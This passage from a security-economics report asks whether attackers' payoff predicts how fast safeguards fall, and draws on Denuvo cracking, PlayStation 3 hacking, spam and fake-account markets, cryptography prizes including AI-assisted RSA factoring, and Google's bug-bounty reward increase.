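Crackers' choice of games suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* lists 26 games that Denuvo accuses voices38 of cracking. They include recent blockbusters, such as Resident Evil Requiem and Black Myth: Wukong, but also the football games FIFA 20 and PES 2020, which newer editions replaced years ago. Few people probably still want a free copy of FIFA 20, but someone who enjoys the puzzle or wants to complete the set could find it worth cracking.

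Reputation is another plausible motive. Crackers sign their releases, and an enthusiast forum called CrackWatch keeps a running list of which games have been cracked. The attention probably matters a lot to a cracker when thousands of people are waiting for a crack that only one or two people in the world can produce.

Some crackers also object to Denuvo itself, because paying customers have to put up with its online checks and many single-player games could stop working if the company turns off its servers. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) describes Voksi, a cracker who defeated the then-latest version alone, as being on a "personal mission". For an attacker like this, stronger protection can be a reason to try harder. Some people who jailbreak AI models without pay have similar motives (see the section on paid contests).

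Unpaid work also helps explain why the timing of cracks looks random. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people, Empress and later voices38, were actively cracking Denuvo. With so few attackers, the time to break a game depends heavily on one person's free time and interests. In the simple model, E becomes the number of evenings one hobbyist has to spare, which depends little on the game's price.

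### Hobbyists and the PlayStation 3

Game consoles provide evidence of what happens when a manufacturer changes the non-monetary payoff of an attack. Console makers block copied games, but they usually also block homebrew, which is software that hobbyists write themselves. In *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk given at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin in December 2010, the group fail0verflow argued that blocking homebrew was a mistake. They said that the people with the skill to defeat a console mostly want to run homebrew or the free operating system Linux, and that pirates then reuse their work. A console that already allows Linux gives these people much less reason to attack it.

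The main example was Sony's PlayStation 3, which let owners install Linux from the start and took unusually long to break. The dates support part of the argument.

| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | The PlayStation 3 goes on sale with a Linux option | 0 |
| September 2009 | Sony releases a slimmer model without the option | 34 |
| January 2010 | George Hotz publishes a partial break | 38 |
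| April 2010 | A Sony update removes Linux from older consoles | 41 |
| August 2010 | A USB device that runs copied games appears | 45 |
| December 2010 | fail0verflow presents a much deeper break | 49 |

Nobody broke the console in the 34 months when every model could run Linux, but hackers broke it within a year and a half of the first restriction, a slimmer model without Linux. However, Hotz's break relied on the Linux option and came before the April update that took Linux away from existing owners, so the update cannot have caused it. Sony gave security as the reason for the update. The slimmer model might have provoked Hotz, although owners who wanted Linux could still use an older console.

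The USB device also counts against the theory. It was a commercial product for people who wanted to play copied games, and it appeared four months before fail0verflow's talk. Hardware can be sold to each user, unlike a PC crack, so console pirates could make money from a break. That market was also more attractive in 2010 than in 2006 because there were many more consoles and games. fail0verflow's explanation is plausible, but evidence from one console is not enough to separate the effect of losing Linux from the effect of the growing payoff to pirates.

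In the simple model, an official way to run Linux is a substitute. It lowers what a hobbyist gains from a break, but not what a seller of piracy devices gains, and it doesn't make the console any harder to attack.

### The general method of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev released a demonstration that weakened the protection of almost every game with Denuvo at once. It used a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath Windows, to intercept Denuvo's checks and supply the expected answers, so crackers no longer had to remove the checks from the game. Strictly speaking, this is a bypass and not a crack, because the protected game stays mostly intact. MKDev published documentation with the demonstration, and others soon adapted the method to more games.

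Attackers broke the copy protection on Resident Evil Requiem within about an hour of its release, according to Tom's Hardware, and on Crimson Desert on its first day. They broke Pragmata's two days before its official launch. By then CrackWatch was reporting that every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets had been cracked or bypassed, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. Attackers also broke the protection on older games quickly. In the spring of 2026 a group called DenuvOwO was releasing bypasses for tens of games a day, according to TechSpot.

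Nothing suggests that the payoff had changed. The games cost the same in March 2026 as in November 2025, and no one had offered a large prize for cracking them. But each game took less work to crack. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* notes that these bypasses are much easier to develop. If the work fell from 500 hours to 5, the simple model predicts a time to break 100 times shorter. With an elasticity of 0.5, the payoff would have to rise 10,000-fold to have the same effect.

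When many products share a safeguard, the payoff from a general break is the combined value of all of them. Attackers cracked small old games in the same few months as the blockbusters, though a prediction based on each game's own price would have had the small old ones last. Schechter and Smith's warning about thieves who spread the cost of an attack over many victims applies here, even though most of the attackers were not after money.

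However, a bypass is worse for players than a crack, because they have to switch off Windows security features and give software from pirates almost complete control of their computers. Later versions required less of this, but players still had to disable the protection that blocks unapproved drivers. Some refused, so voices38's conventional cracks stayed popular. The cracker's output rose over the summer of 2026 and reached five games on a single day in September. A break that most players would accept can therefore still come months after the first break.

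Irdeto promised technical countermeasures in March 2026. In September Denuvo also tried to raise the expected penalty by suing voices38 in a US federal court, seeking damages and a ban on cracking any Denuvo game, including future ones. DenuvOwO shut down later that month, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited legal action as a concern. This fits the payoff condition from the first section, because people who earn little or nothing from an attack have little reason to accept even a small risk of ruinous damages.

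VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that voices38, the actual target of the lawsuit, responded that "everything will continue as normal". After a short gap, voices38 released another crack in October. In November Denuvo told the court that its requests to Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company behind Steam, had not produced a name. Discord had almost no data, Reddit refused, and Valve's records for seven accounts pointed to several countries. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, adds that a crack of Phantom Blade Zero had appeared a few days earlier. Either voices38 thinks the chance of being caught is very small, or the rewards of cracking, whatever they are, still seem worth the risk.

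## Spam filters and fake-account checks

A game's copy protection fails on a particular date, but a spam filter has no such date. Some spam gets through from the first day, and most of it never does. A more useful measure of a filter's strength is what it costs to get one message into an inbox:

cost per delivered message = cost per message sent ÷ share that reaches an inbox.

If sending a million emails costs $80 and the filter lets through one in a hundred, each delivered message costs $0.008. An update that lets through only one in ten thousand raises that to $0.80. Time to break is then the time spammers need to bring the cost per delivered message back down after an update.

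### What a million spam emails earn

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the income from spam by infiltrating a working spam operation, the Storm botnet. This network of hijacked computers took its instructions through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of them. They changed the links in outgoing pharmacy adverts to point to a harmless copy of the shop. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy and showed an error page at the checkout, so its "sales" are attempted purchases.

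| Stage | Total over 26 days | Per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the bots were told to send | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, so

revenue per million emails = $2,731.88 ÷ 347.6 = $7.86.

With so few purchases, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about $5 to $11. Even the top of that range was far below the going rate of just under $80 per million for hiring someone to send spam. A hired spammer would also have had to split the revenue with the pharmacy.

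Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues think its owners ran the campaign themselves and so paid only to build and maintain the botnet. They estimated they saw 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put its total pharmacy revenue at about $7,000 a day. If Storm sent spam all year at the rate of its active days, its annual revenue would be roughly $3.5 million, and the owners would get about half.

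Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The costs include people's wasted time, extra servers and filters (Hern 2012, *The economics of spam*). In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the loss at $100 for every $1 of spammer profit, three times the ratio for car theft. A forecast of attackers' effort based on the harm they do would therefore be far too high.

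### How filters change the spammer's costs

Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its adverts to test accounts they controlled. Gmail put about 68 in every million pharmacy emails in the inbox, and a commercial filter at their university let through about 1,310. At $80 per million emails sent, a delivered message would have cost $1.17 on Gmail and 6 cents at the university. Each visit to the shop was worth only 26 cents in revenue, so a spammer paying the full rate would have lost money on Gmail even if everyone who received the advert had clicked. These figures come from one short campaign, and the researchers warn against using them to rank filters. They also found many small email domains with no effective filtering, and much of the income may have come from these.

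Most of the bots were on a widely used blacklist before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Among those added later, the median delay was an hour and a half. Spammers had already adapted to such defences by using large botnets, which gave them a supply of fresh addresses, and by automatically varying the text of each message. They also sent more spam to make up for blocked messages.

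Better filtering can increase the volume of spam. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a botnet's owners earn $4 per million emails and spend $1 sending them. A filter that halves the number of delivered messages cuts their profit from $3 to $1 per million, and they can recover the loss by sending three times as many.

### Cutting off the payments

If banks refuse the customers' payments, the $4 in that example falls to zero, however much email the spammer sends. This was the idea behind Click Trajectories, a project that Savage (2013) describes as a search for bottlenecks in the spam business. Most spammers worked on commission for affiliate programmes, which ran the shops, took the payments and shipped the goods. For the project, Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from these shops in 2011 to find out which banks handled the money. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues,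 2012), three banks processed payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam in the study.

Banks are also much harder to replace than other parts of the business. A spammer who loses a web address can buy another within minutes for a few dollars. A shop that loses its bank may need weeks to find a new one and can lose money the bank is holding. Banks commonly kept back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, so a shop taking $500,000 a month could have $300,000 at stake.

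Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits in June 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases to identify the sellers' banks and file complaints. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes through this period and placed 429 successful orders over two years. The campaign against counterfeit software was the most effective. In November 2011, a major software manufacturer began filing complaints against the accounts that collected payment for counterfeit copies, and McCoy and colleagues report that online credit-card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. From then on, the shops also refused many of the researchers' orders. A Latvian bank that several of the programmes used failed in an unrelated crisis at about the same time, but the refusals continued long afterwards.

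Pharmacies suffered less. Some programmes closed, and others completed fewer orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment, but many changed banks. In February 2011, even before the new rules, several of the largest had moved together from one bank in Azerbaijan to another, and others later found banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China. Payment processors also learned to screen out investigators' test purchases (McCoy, 2016). Cutting off payments therefore started its own arms race, but each round took the attackers far more time and money than rewording an email.

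Cutting off payments works only if customers don't follow the seller to another payment method. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. The records end in July 2016, and the effect might be smaller now that more people own cryptocurrency.

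### Fake accounts

Spammers on social media need accounts, and some buy them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and used them to build a detector, which helped Twitter disable several million accounts. The sellers had been responsible for 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, and had earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

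The crackdown provides a rare measurement of how quickly attackers recover. Right afterwards, Twitter immediately suspended 90% of the new accounts the researchers bought, but two weeks later it suspended only 54%, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Put a Dent in the Twitter Underground*. If the list price stayed the same, an account that survived purchase cost ten times that price at first and about 2.2 times two weeks later.

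Many sites now also require a phone number. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues found in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others, whereas solving a CAPTCHA added less than a tenth of a cent. But the price of one verification can overstate what an attacker pays per account. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses earlier prices for verifying Google accounts, which were 14 cents for a code and 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card. A code works for one account, but attackers often used the same number for five or more. At five accounts, a 42-cent SIM card costs 8.4 cents per account.

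The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers currently charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the index, which covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

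| Market | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

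Verifying a fake account in Japan costs 19 times as much as in the United States, but a Japanese account is probably not worth 19 times as much to a scammer. Researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Price differences between countries therefore seem to reflect the attacker's costs more than the payoff.

List prices also don't reflect differences in quality. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If both charged 10 cents per attempt, a working account would cost 48 cents from the first and about 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which are easier for platforms to block.

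Elections are a better test of payoff because the value of influencing voters rises while the check stays much the same. The researchers compared prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an influence campaign needs local ones. A Facebook account registered in a cheaper country works just as well, which probably keeps the local price from rising.

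The increases are small in absolute terms. At the average WhatsApp price, 10,000 accounts would cost about $11,700 before an election instead of $10,200. The price data also cannot show who bought the accounts or how many, so we cannot use them to calculate an elasticity of effort.

These prices matter for AI developers too. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer verifications. Clymer and colleagues count the delay from account bans as part of an AI model's protection, but a ban causes little delay if the attacker can replace the account cheaply.

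### AI-written spam

Generative AI makes convincing messages cheaper to produce, but it would not necessarily have made Storm's campaign more profitable. Storm already varied its text automatically at almost no cost. If an AI model charged a hundredth of a cent per email, a million emails would cost $100 to write, almost 13 times what a million of Storm's pharmacy adverts brought in. AI writing would be profitable only if it got many more messages through filters or persuaded many more people to buy. It therefore seems better suited to fraud that earns a lot from each victim, where tailoring a message to the recipient used to require human effort.

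The recent evidence shows that attackers use AI, but it gives little indication of whether email filters are becoming less effective. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. They say such bots are becoming more persuasive and harder to spot, but their index measures the price of accounts, not how many messages get past a filter.

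Defenders also use AI. Google suspended more than 700,000 accounts that were running adverts with AI-generated impersonations of public figures, and reports of that scam fell by 90%, according to PPC Land's *Google tightens phone number policy to combat fraud in ads*. This is encouraging, but an advertising platform can suspend an advertiser's account, while an email provider often has to judge messages from senders it does not control. User reports also leave out scams that nobody recognised.

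### Volume and persistence

For spam, payoff predicts how much attackers send and how long they keep going better than it predicts how quickly they get past a new defence. Storm's owners kept sending because even $7.86 per million emails could be profitable at their low costs, and counterfeit software sales collapsed when the sellers had trouble collecting card payments. The speed of recovery seems to depend more on what the attacker has to replace. Rewording a message is automatic, restocking Twitter accounts took about two weeks, and finding a new bank could take longer. None of these studies compared recovery times for high and low payoffs against the same defence, so payoff could still have a moderate effect on speed.

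## Prizes for breaking cryptography

Prizes for breaking cryptography come closer than spam does to a fair test of whether payoff predicts how fast a safeguard is broken, because the payoff, start date and result are all on record, as they are for few other attacks. A sponsor publishes a problem and a sum of money on a known date, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. The winner has to come forward to collect, which makes the outcome public.

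### The RSA factoring challenge

RSA is one of the most widely used forms of encryption. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can read the user's messages. Multiplying two primes is easy, but factoring the result gets much harder as the number gets longer. Websites now use numbers of at least 2,048 bits.

In 1977, RSA's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could factor a 129-digit number, a task Rivest estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers did it in 1994, when the prize came to less than 20 cents per volunteer. By then the inventors' company had published a longer list of numbers with cash prizes, as Hall recounts in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* In May 2001 the company raised the prizes to between $10,000 and $200,000. Trei (2001) wrote in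 *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges* that the company hoped the larger sums would spur new research. The company ended the contest in 2007.

The table shows the main results. The prizes and early dates come from MathWorld (2005), an online mathematics encyclopedia. The older numbers are named for their length in decimal digits, and those added in 2001 for their length in bits.

| Number | Bits | Prize | Date factored |
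|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | $100 | April 1994 |
| RSA-576 | 576 | $10,000 | December 2003 |
| RSA-200 | 663 | None | May 2005 |
| RSA-640 | 640 | $20,000 | November 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | $50,000 until 2007 | December 2009 |
| RSA-704 | 704 | $30,000 until 2007 | July 2012 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | None | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | None | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | $75,000 until 2007 | 19 September 2026 |
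| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | $100,000 until 2007 | No public factorisation |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | $200,000 until 2007 | No public factorisation |

The end of the contest is a natural experiment, because the payoff fell to zero while the numbers stayed the same, and people kept factoring them. The team that factored RSA-768 was too late to collect the $50,000 prize, as reported in Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. The main stage of the calculation would have taken a single processor about 1,500 years, according to MathWorld. It took the team almost two years, so most of the work was probably done after the prize was withdrawn.

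RSA-250 never had a prize in the later contest. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, that computation would cost about $1.2 million.

Even while the prizes were on offer, they did not determine which numbers people attacked. A group led by the mathematician Jens Franke factored RSA-200, which had no prize, six months before it factored RSA-640, which had a $20,000 prize and needed roughly half as much computing. A group working for the money would have factored RSA-640 first.

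The record rose more slowly in later years. It went from 512 bits in August 1999 to 663 in May 2005 and 768 in December 2009, but took another ten years to reach 829. The end of the prizes probably doesn't explain the slowdown, which began more than two years later, when the computing already cost far more than any prize for a number within reach. The teams were mostly academics, who gain a publication and a reputation from a record. The experiment therefore suggests that prizes of this size had little effect on people who already had other reasons to do the work. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a prize of several million dollars.

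### Two records in 16 days

RSA-250 held the factoring record for six and a half years. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on 19 September. Lu used Cognition's coding agent, Devin, and Weis credits Claude in *RSA-896* (2026). Both ran the calculations on otherwise idle graphics processors (GPUs). Ivezic notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that RSA-2048 is still out of reach of ordinary computers.

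The prize was zero throughout this period, so it cannot explain the timing, but the cost had fallen a great deal. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing, which would cost about $3.5 million at the same 5 cents per core-hour. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that the calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at $414,000. The main calculation took two weeks. Lu used a well-known method and existing open-source software, but with Devin's help he moved the slowest parts onto GPUs and made the longest stage about ten times cheaper.

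Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. At Lu's cost per GPU-day, that would come to about $930,000, or 12 times the $75,000 prize RSA-896 once carried. An outsider who had to rent the machines would have lost money even if the prize had still been on offer. Someone with access to idle machines might have made a profit, because running them uses electricity but costs their owner much less than the rental price.

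A factoring record is good publicity for Cognition, which sells Devin, and for Anthropic, which sells Claude. That might justify spending $414,000, which a university would struggle to find. The payoff to an AI company has probably grown since 2020, so the records don't isolate the effect of lower costs. But the software improvements alone would have made RSA-260 far more affordable.

Factoring large numbers has been getting easier for decades, and an attack that is easy enough needs almost no payoff. In 1999, factoring a 512-bit number was a major achievement. In 2026, Matthew McPherrin did it on a desktop computer, using the keys of a company that had closed long before. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (2026), he admits to having no good reason to do this except that "it seems like fun".

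### One idea that broke a whole scheme

Factoring records usually rise gradually, but a new mathematical idea can suddenly break a scheme. SIKE was an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in principle break RSA. Microsoft researchers had helped design it, and in 2021 the company offered prizes for breaking two deliberately weakened versions, $5,000 for the smaller and $50,000 for the larger.

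Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto won the $5,000 that August with a known type of attack. It took just under 10 core-years on a university cluster and a huge amount of storage. At 5 cents per core-hour, the computing would cost about $4,400. This is the only case here in which the prize could plausibly have paid for the work, though it would have left almost nothing for the researchers' time.

On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published a completely different attack, based on a theorem from 1997. It broke the $5,000 version in about four minutes on a single processor core, using less than a millionth of the computing used the year before. The $50,000 version took about six minutes, and the smallest full-strength version, which had no prize, took about an hour. NIST, the US standards agency, had picked SIKE for further study less than four weeks earlier.

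In the simple model, D fell by a factor of a million while V stayed the same. The prize probably brought SIKE some extra attention, but there is no evidence that Castryck and Decru were working for the money. The idea behind the scheme dated from 2011, and experts had examined it for a decade without finding the flaw. Nobody could have predicted the date of the break from the size of the prize or how fast computers were improving.

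AI may make such ideas cheaper to find. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, another scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the model found both mostly on its own, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and halved the strength of its keys. Years of expert review had missed the weakness. Neither attack affects any system in use, but if $100,000 can pay for a serious search for new ideas, future prizes of that size may attract people who would not have spent years studying the mathematics.

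### The origin of the NIST curve seeds

A problem can also go unsolved because everyone is looking in the wrong place. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect a large share of internet traffic. The curves came from unexplained starting numbers, or seeds, supplied by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some people suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could secretly break.

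The accepted story was that the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas had made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by scrambling a joke phrase, then forgotten the phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the phrase, or $36,864 if the winner gave the money to charity (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*). Members of the Ethereum cryptocurrency community then tried to raise more money for the bounty (*Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*).

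Nobody claimed the bounty for three years. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998, and that there had never been a phrase.

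Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the result. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) also explains why a hidden weakness is now much less plausible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA could have chosen among 16 curves for each second, it would have had only about a billion options. That is too few to search for the sort of rare weak curve people had worried about.

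A computer can run through 63 million starting times quickly, so the puzzle was easy for anyone with the right idea. Doubling the bounty would mostly have led people to guess more phrases, which could never have produced the answer. The Anthropic team doesn't seem to have solved the puzzle for the money, because it gave the whole prize to the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, a free service that helps secure websites.

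### The SHA-1 collision bounty

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and an attacker can use one to pass off a harmful file as a safe one. In September 2013 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd set up a bounty for a SHA-1 collision. Todd locked it with Bitcoin's own payment rules, so that anyone who supplied a collision could take the money without asking a sponsor or a judge. (The next section covers the much larger sums held in smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency.)

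The bounty went unclaimed for more than three years. On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision, which they had produced to persuade people to stop using SHA-1. Someone used it the same day to collect the bounty of about 2.5 bitcoins, then worth just under $3,000. The researchers estimated that renting computers for the most expensive part of their calculation would cost at least $110,000, so the bounty had never been nearly large enough to pay for the work.

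SHA-1 was also known to be weak long before anyone claimed the bounty. Chinese cryptographers described a way to find collisions in 2005, and by 2013 experts were advising people to replace it. People could infer from the unclaimed bounty only that a collision still cost more than a few thousand dollars.

The prize payment is misleading in the other direction. Schechter treats the price of a working break as an upper limit on the cost to break. That was correct once the researchers had published their collision, because anyone could copy it for free. But an analyst who saw only the payment record might conclude that someone had broken SHA-1 for less than $3,000.

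### What an unclaimed prize can show

An unclaimed prize does not prove that a system is secure. Schechter used unclaimed rewards to set a lower bound on the cost to break a system, but that bound reflects only what people believe. Just before Castryck and Decru had their idea for an attack, experts would have put the cost of breaking full-strength SIKE at far more than $50,000, but soon afterwards the necessary computing cost a few cents.

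How much an unclaimed prize reveals depends on how much work it attracts. Suppose that a new scheme is equally likely to be strong or to have a serious flaw, and that researchers who are already studying it have a 10% chance of finding such a flaw each year. If five years pass without a break,

chance that it is flawed = 0.9⁵ ÷ (1 + 0.9⁵) ≈ 37%.

If a prize doubles the effort, the yearly chance of finding a flaw rises to 19%, and after five unclaimed years the chance that the scheme is flawed is about 26%. The prize helps, but most of the reassurance would have come without it. A prize that attracts no extra effort adds no reassurance, and even a lot of effort adds little if everyone tries the same mistaken approach, as with the curve seeds. A sponsor would learn more from an unclaimed prize by recording how many people tried, for how long and with what methods. Unclaimed jailbreak bounties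 raise the same problem (see the section on paid contests).

For RSA, the prizes were also tiny compared with the differences in difficulty. The work needed to factor a number N with the best known general method is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares this estimate with the 2001 prizes, taking RSA-576 as the starting point.

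| Number | Prize, relative to RSA-576 | Estimated work, relative to RSA-576 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA-768 | 5 | 560 |
| RSA-896 | 7.5 | 23,000 |
| RSA-1024 | 10 | 690,000 |
| RSA-2048 | 20 | 800 trillion |

From the bottom of the list to the top, the prize rises 20-fold and the work required rises 800 trillion-fold, so difficulty grows roughly as the 11th power of the prize. It would make hardly any difference whether effort rose in proportion to the prize (an elasticity of one) or did not respond to it (an elasticity of zero). The numbers with the largest prizes would last longest in either case.

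The prizes were therefore a poor measure of security. If the $200,000 prize for RSA-2048 were still on offer and unclaimed, that would show only that factoring the number costs more than $200,000. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the record, estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At $930,000 for RSA-896, factoring RSA-2048 with current methods would cost more than $30 quadrillion. People trust RSA-2048 because of this estimate and decades of failed attempts to find a better method, and an unclaimed $200,000 prize would add almost nothing to that trust.

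A prize can also fail because the attacker can gain more another way. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, so factoring it with the methods of September 2026 would cost roughly $28 million. Only someone who expected to gain far more than the old $100,000 prize would spend that, such as an intelligence agency that wanted to read old messages. The agency would have a strong reason to keep the result secret.

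Some breaks fall outside a prize's terms. The RSA contest paid only for factors, so someone who could forge signatures without factoring could do serious damage but would have nothing to submit. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) describes such a forgery method, which needs far less computing than earlier attacks. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents helped to reduce the computing needed for these forgeries with 1,024-bit keys and also found a way to factor the keys with less computing, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

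A list of problems that get steadily harder is more informative than one large prize. Each RSA number that someone factors shows how far the methods have come, and the gap to 2,048 bits gives users some idea of how long they have to replace their keys. Such a list is a useful guide only while attacks improve gradually. Microsoft's two SIKE problems formed a short list, and when Udovenko and Vitto solved the easier one in 2021, their result was in line with the designers' expectations. Eleven months later, the harder problem and the full-strength scheme were broken on the same day.

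## Software flaws: bug bounties and smart contracts

The RSA prizes were too small to show how people would respond to large ones. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in a company's software, offer a better test. When a company raises its rates, the software stays much the same, so the change is close to the experiment proposed in the first section. The number of reports also gives a time to break. If a programme receives reports of two serious flaws a month, the average time between them is about two weeks.

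### Google's reward increase of July 2024

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty programme, having barely changed them since 2013. The top posted reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The largest increases were for "Tier 0" targets, where a flaw could have global impact, while rewards for the least sensitive targets stayed the same.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to find out what happened next. Their data cover 957 separate flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes that had kept their rates about the same, one for ways of abusing Google's products and one for its open-source software. Those two programmes received reports of 367 flaws from 199 people.

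To get an elasticity, the team divided the percentage rise in flaws per month by the percentage rise in the average reward paid. For all flaws together,

elasticity = 36.6% ÷ 177.0% ≈ 0.21.

The table shows this result and two of the results for more valuable reports. High-merit reports are those Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good.

| Type of flaw | Flaws a month, before and after | Average reward paid, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
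|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 and 48.3 | $1,507 and $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High merit | 1.5 and 5.7 | $5,064 and $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70–9.00) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 and 3.33 | $7,417 and $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

For flaws that reviewers rated high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.26, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.65. Severity describes how bad the attack is, and the tier describes how sensitive the target is. Google had raised its rates most for sensitive targets, and the response was by far the largest for those targets.

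The Tier 0 figure has a wide interval because it is based on very few flaws. The monthly averages imply about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The new reward table also described the top category differently, so part of the rise could come from how reviewers sorted the flaws. Still, the average wait for a Tier 0 flaw fell from three months to about nine days, while the average payment slightly more than doubled.

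These elasticities cannot go straight into the simple model from the first section, where effort grows as payoff raised to the power e. For small changes, e and the ratio of percentages are nearly the same, but for changes this large they differ. The matching value is

e = ln(flaws after ÷ flaws before) ÷ ln(reward after ÷ reward before).

This gives about 0.3 for all flaws, 1.6 for high-merit reports and 2.9 for Tier 0, compared with the invented 0.5 in the earlier examples. If e is 0.3, doubling the payoff shortens the wait for the next flaw by about a fifth. If it is 1.6, the wait falls by two thirds. (The section on sizing a red-team budget uses these figures.)

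### How far the reward explains the rise

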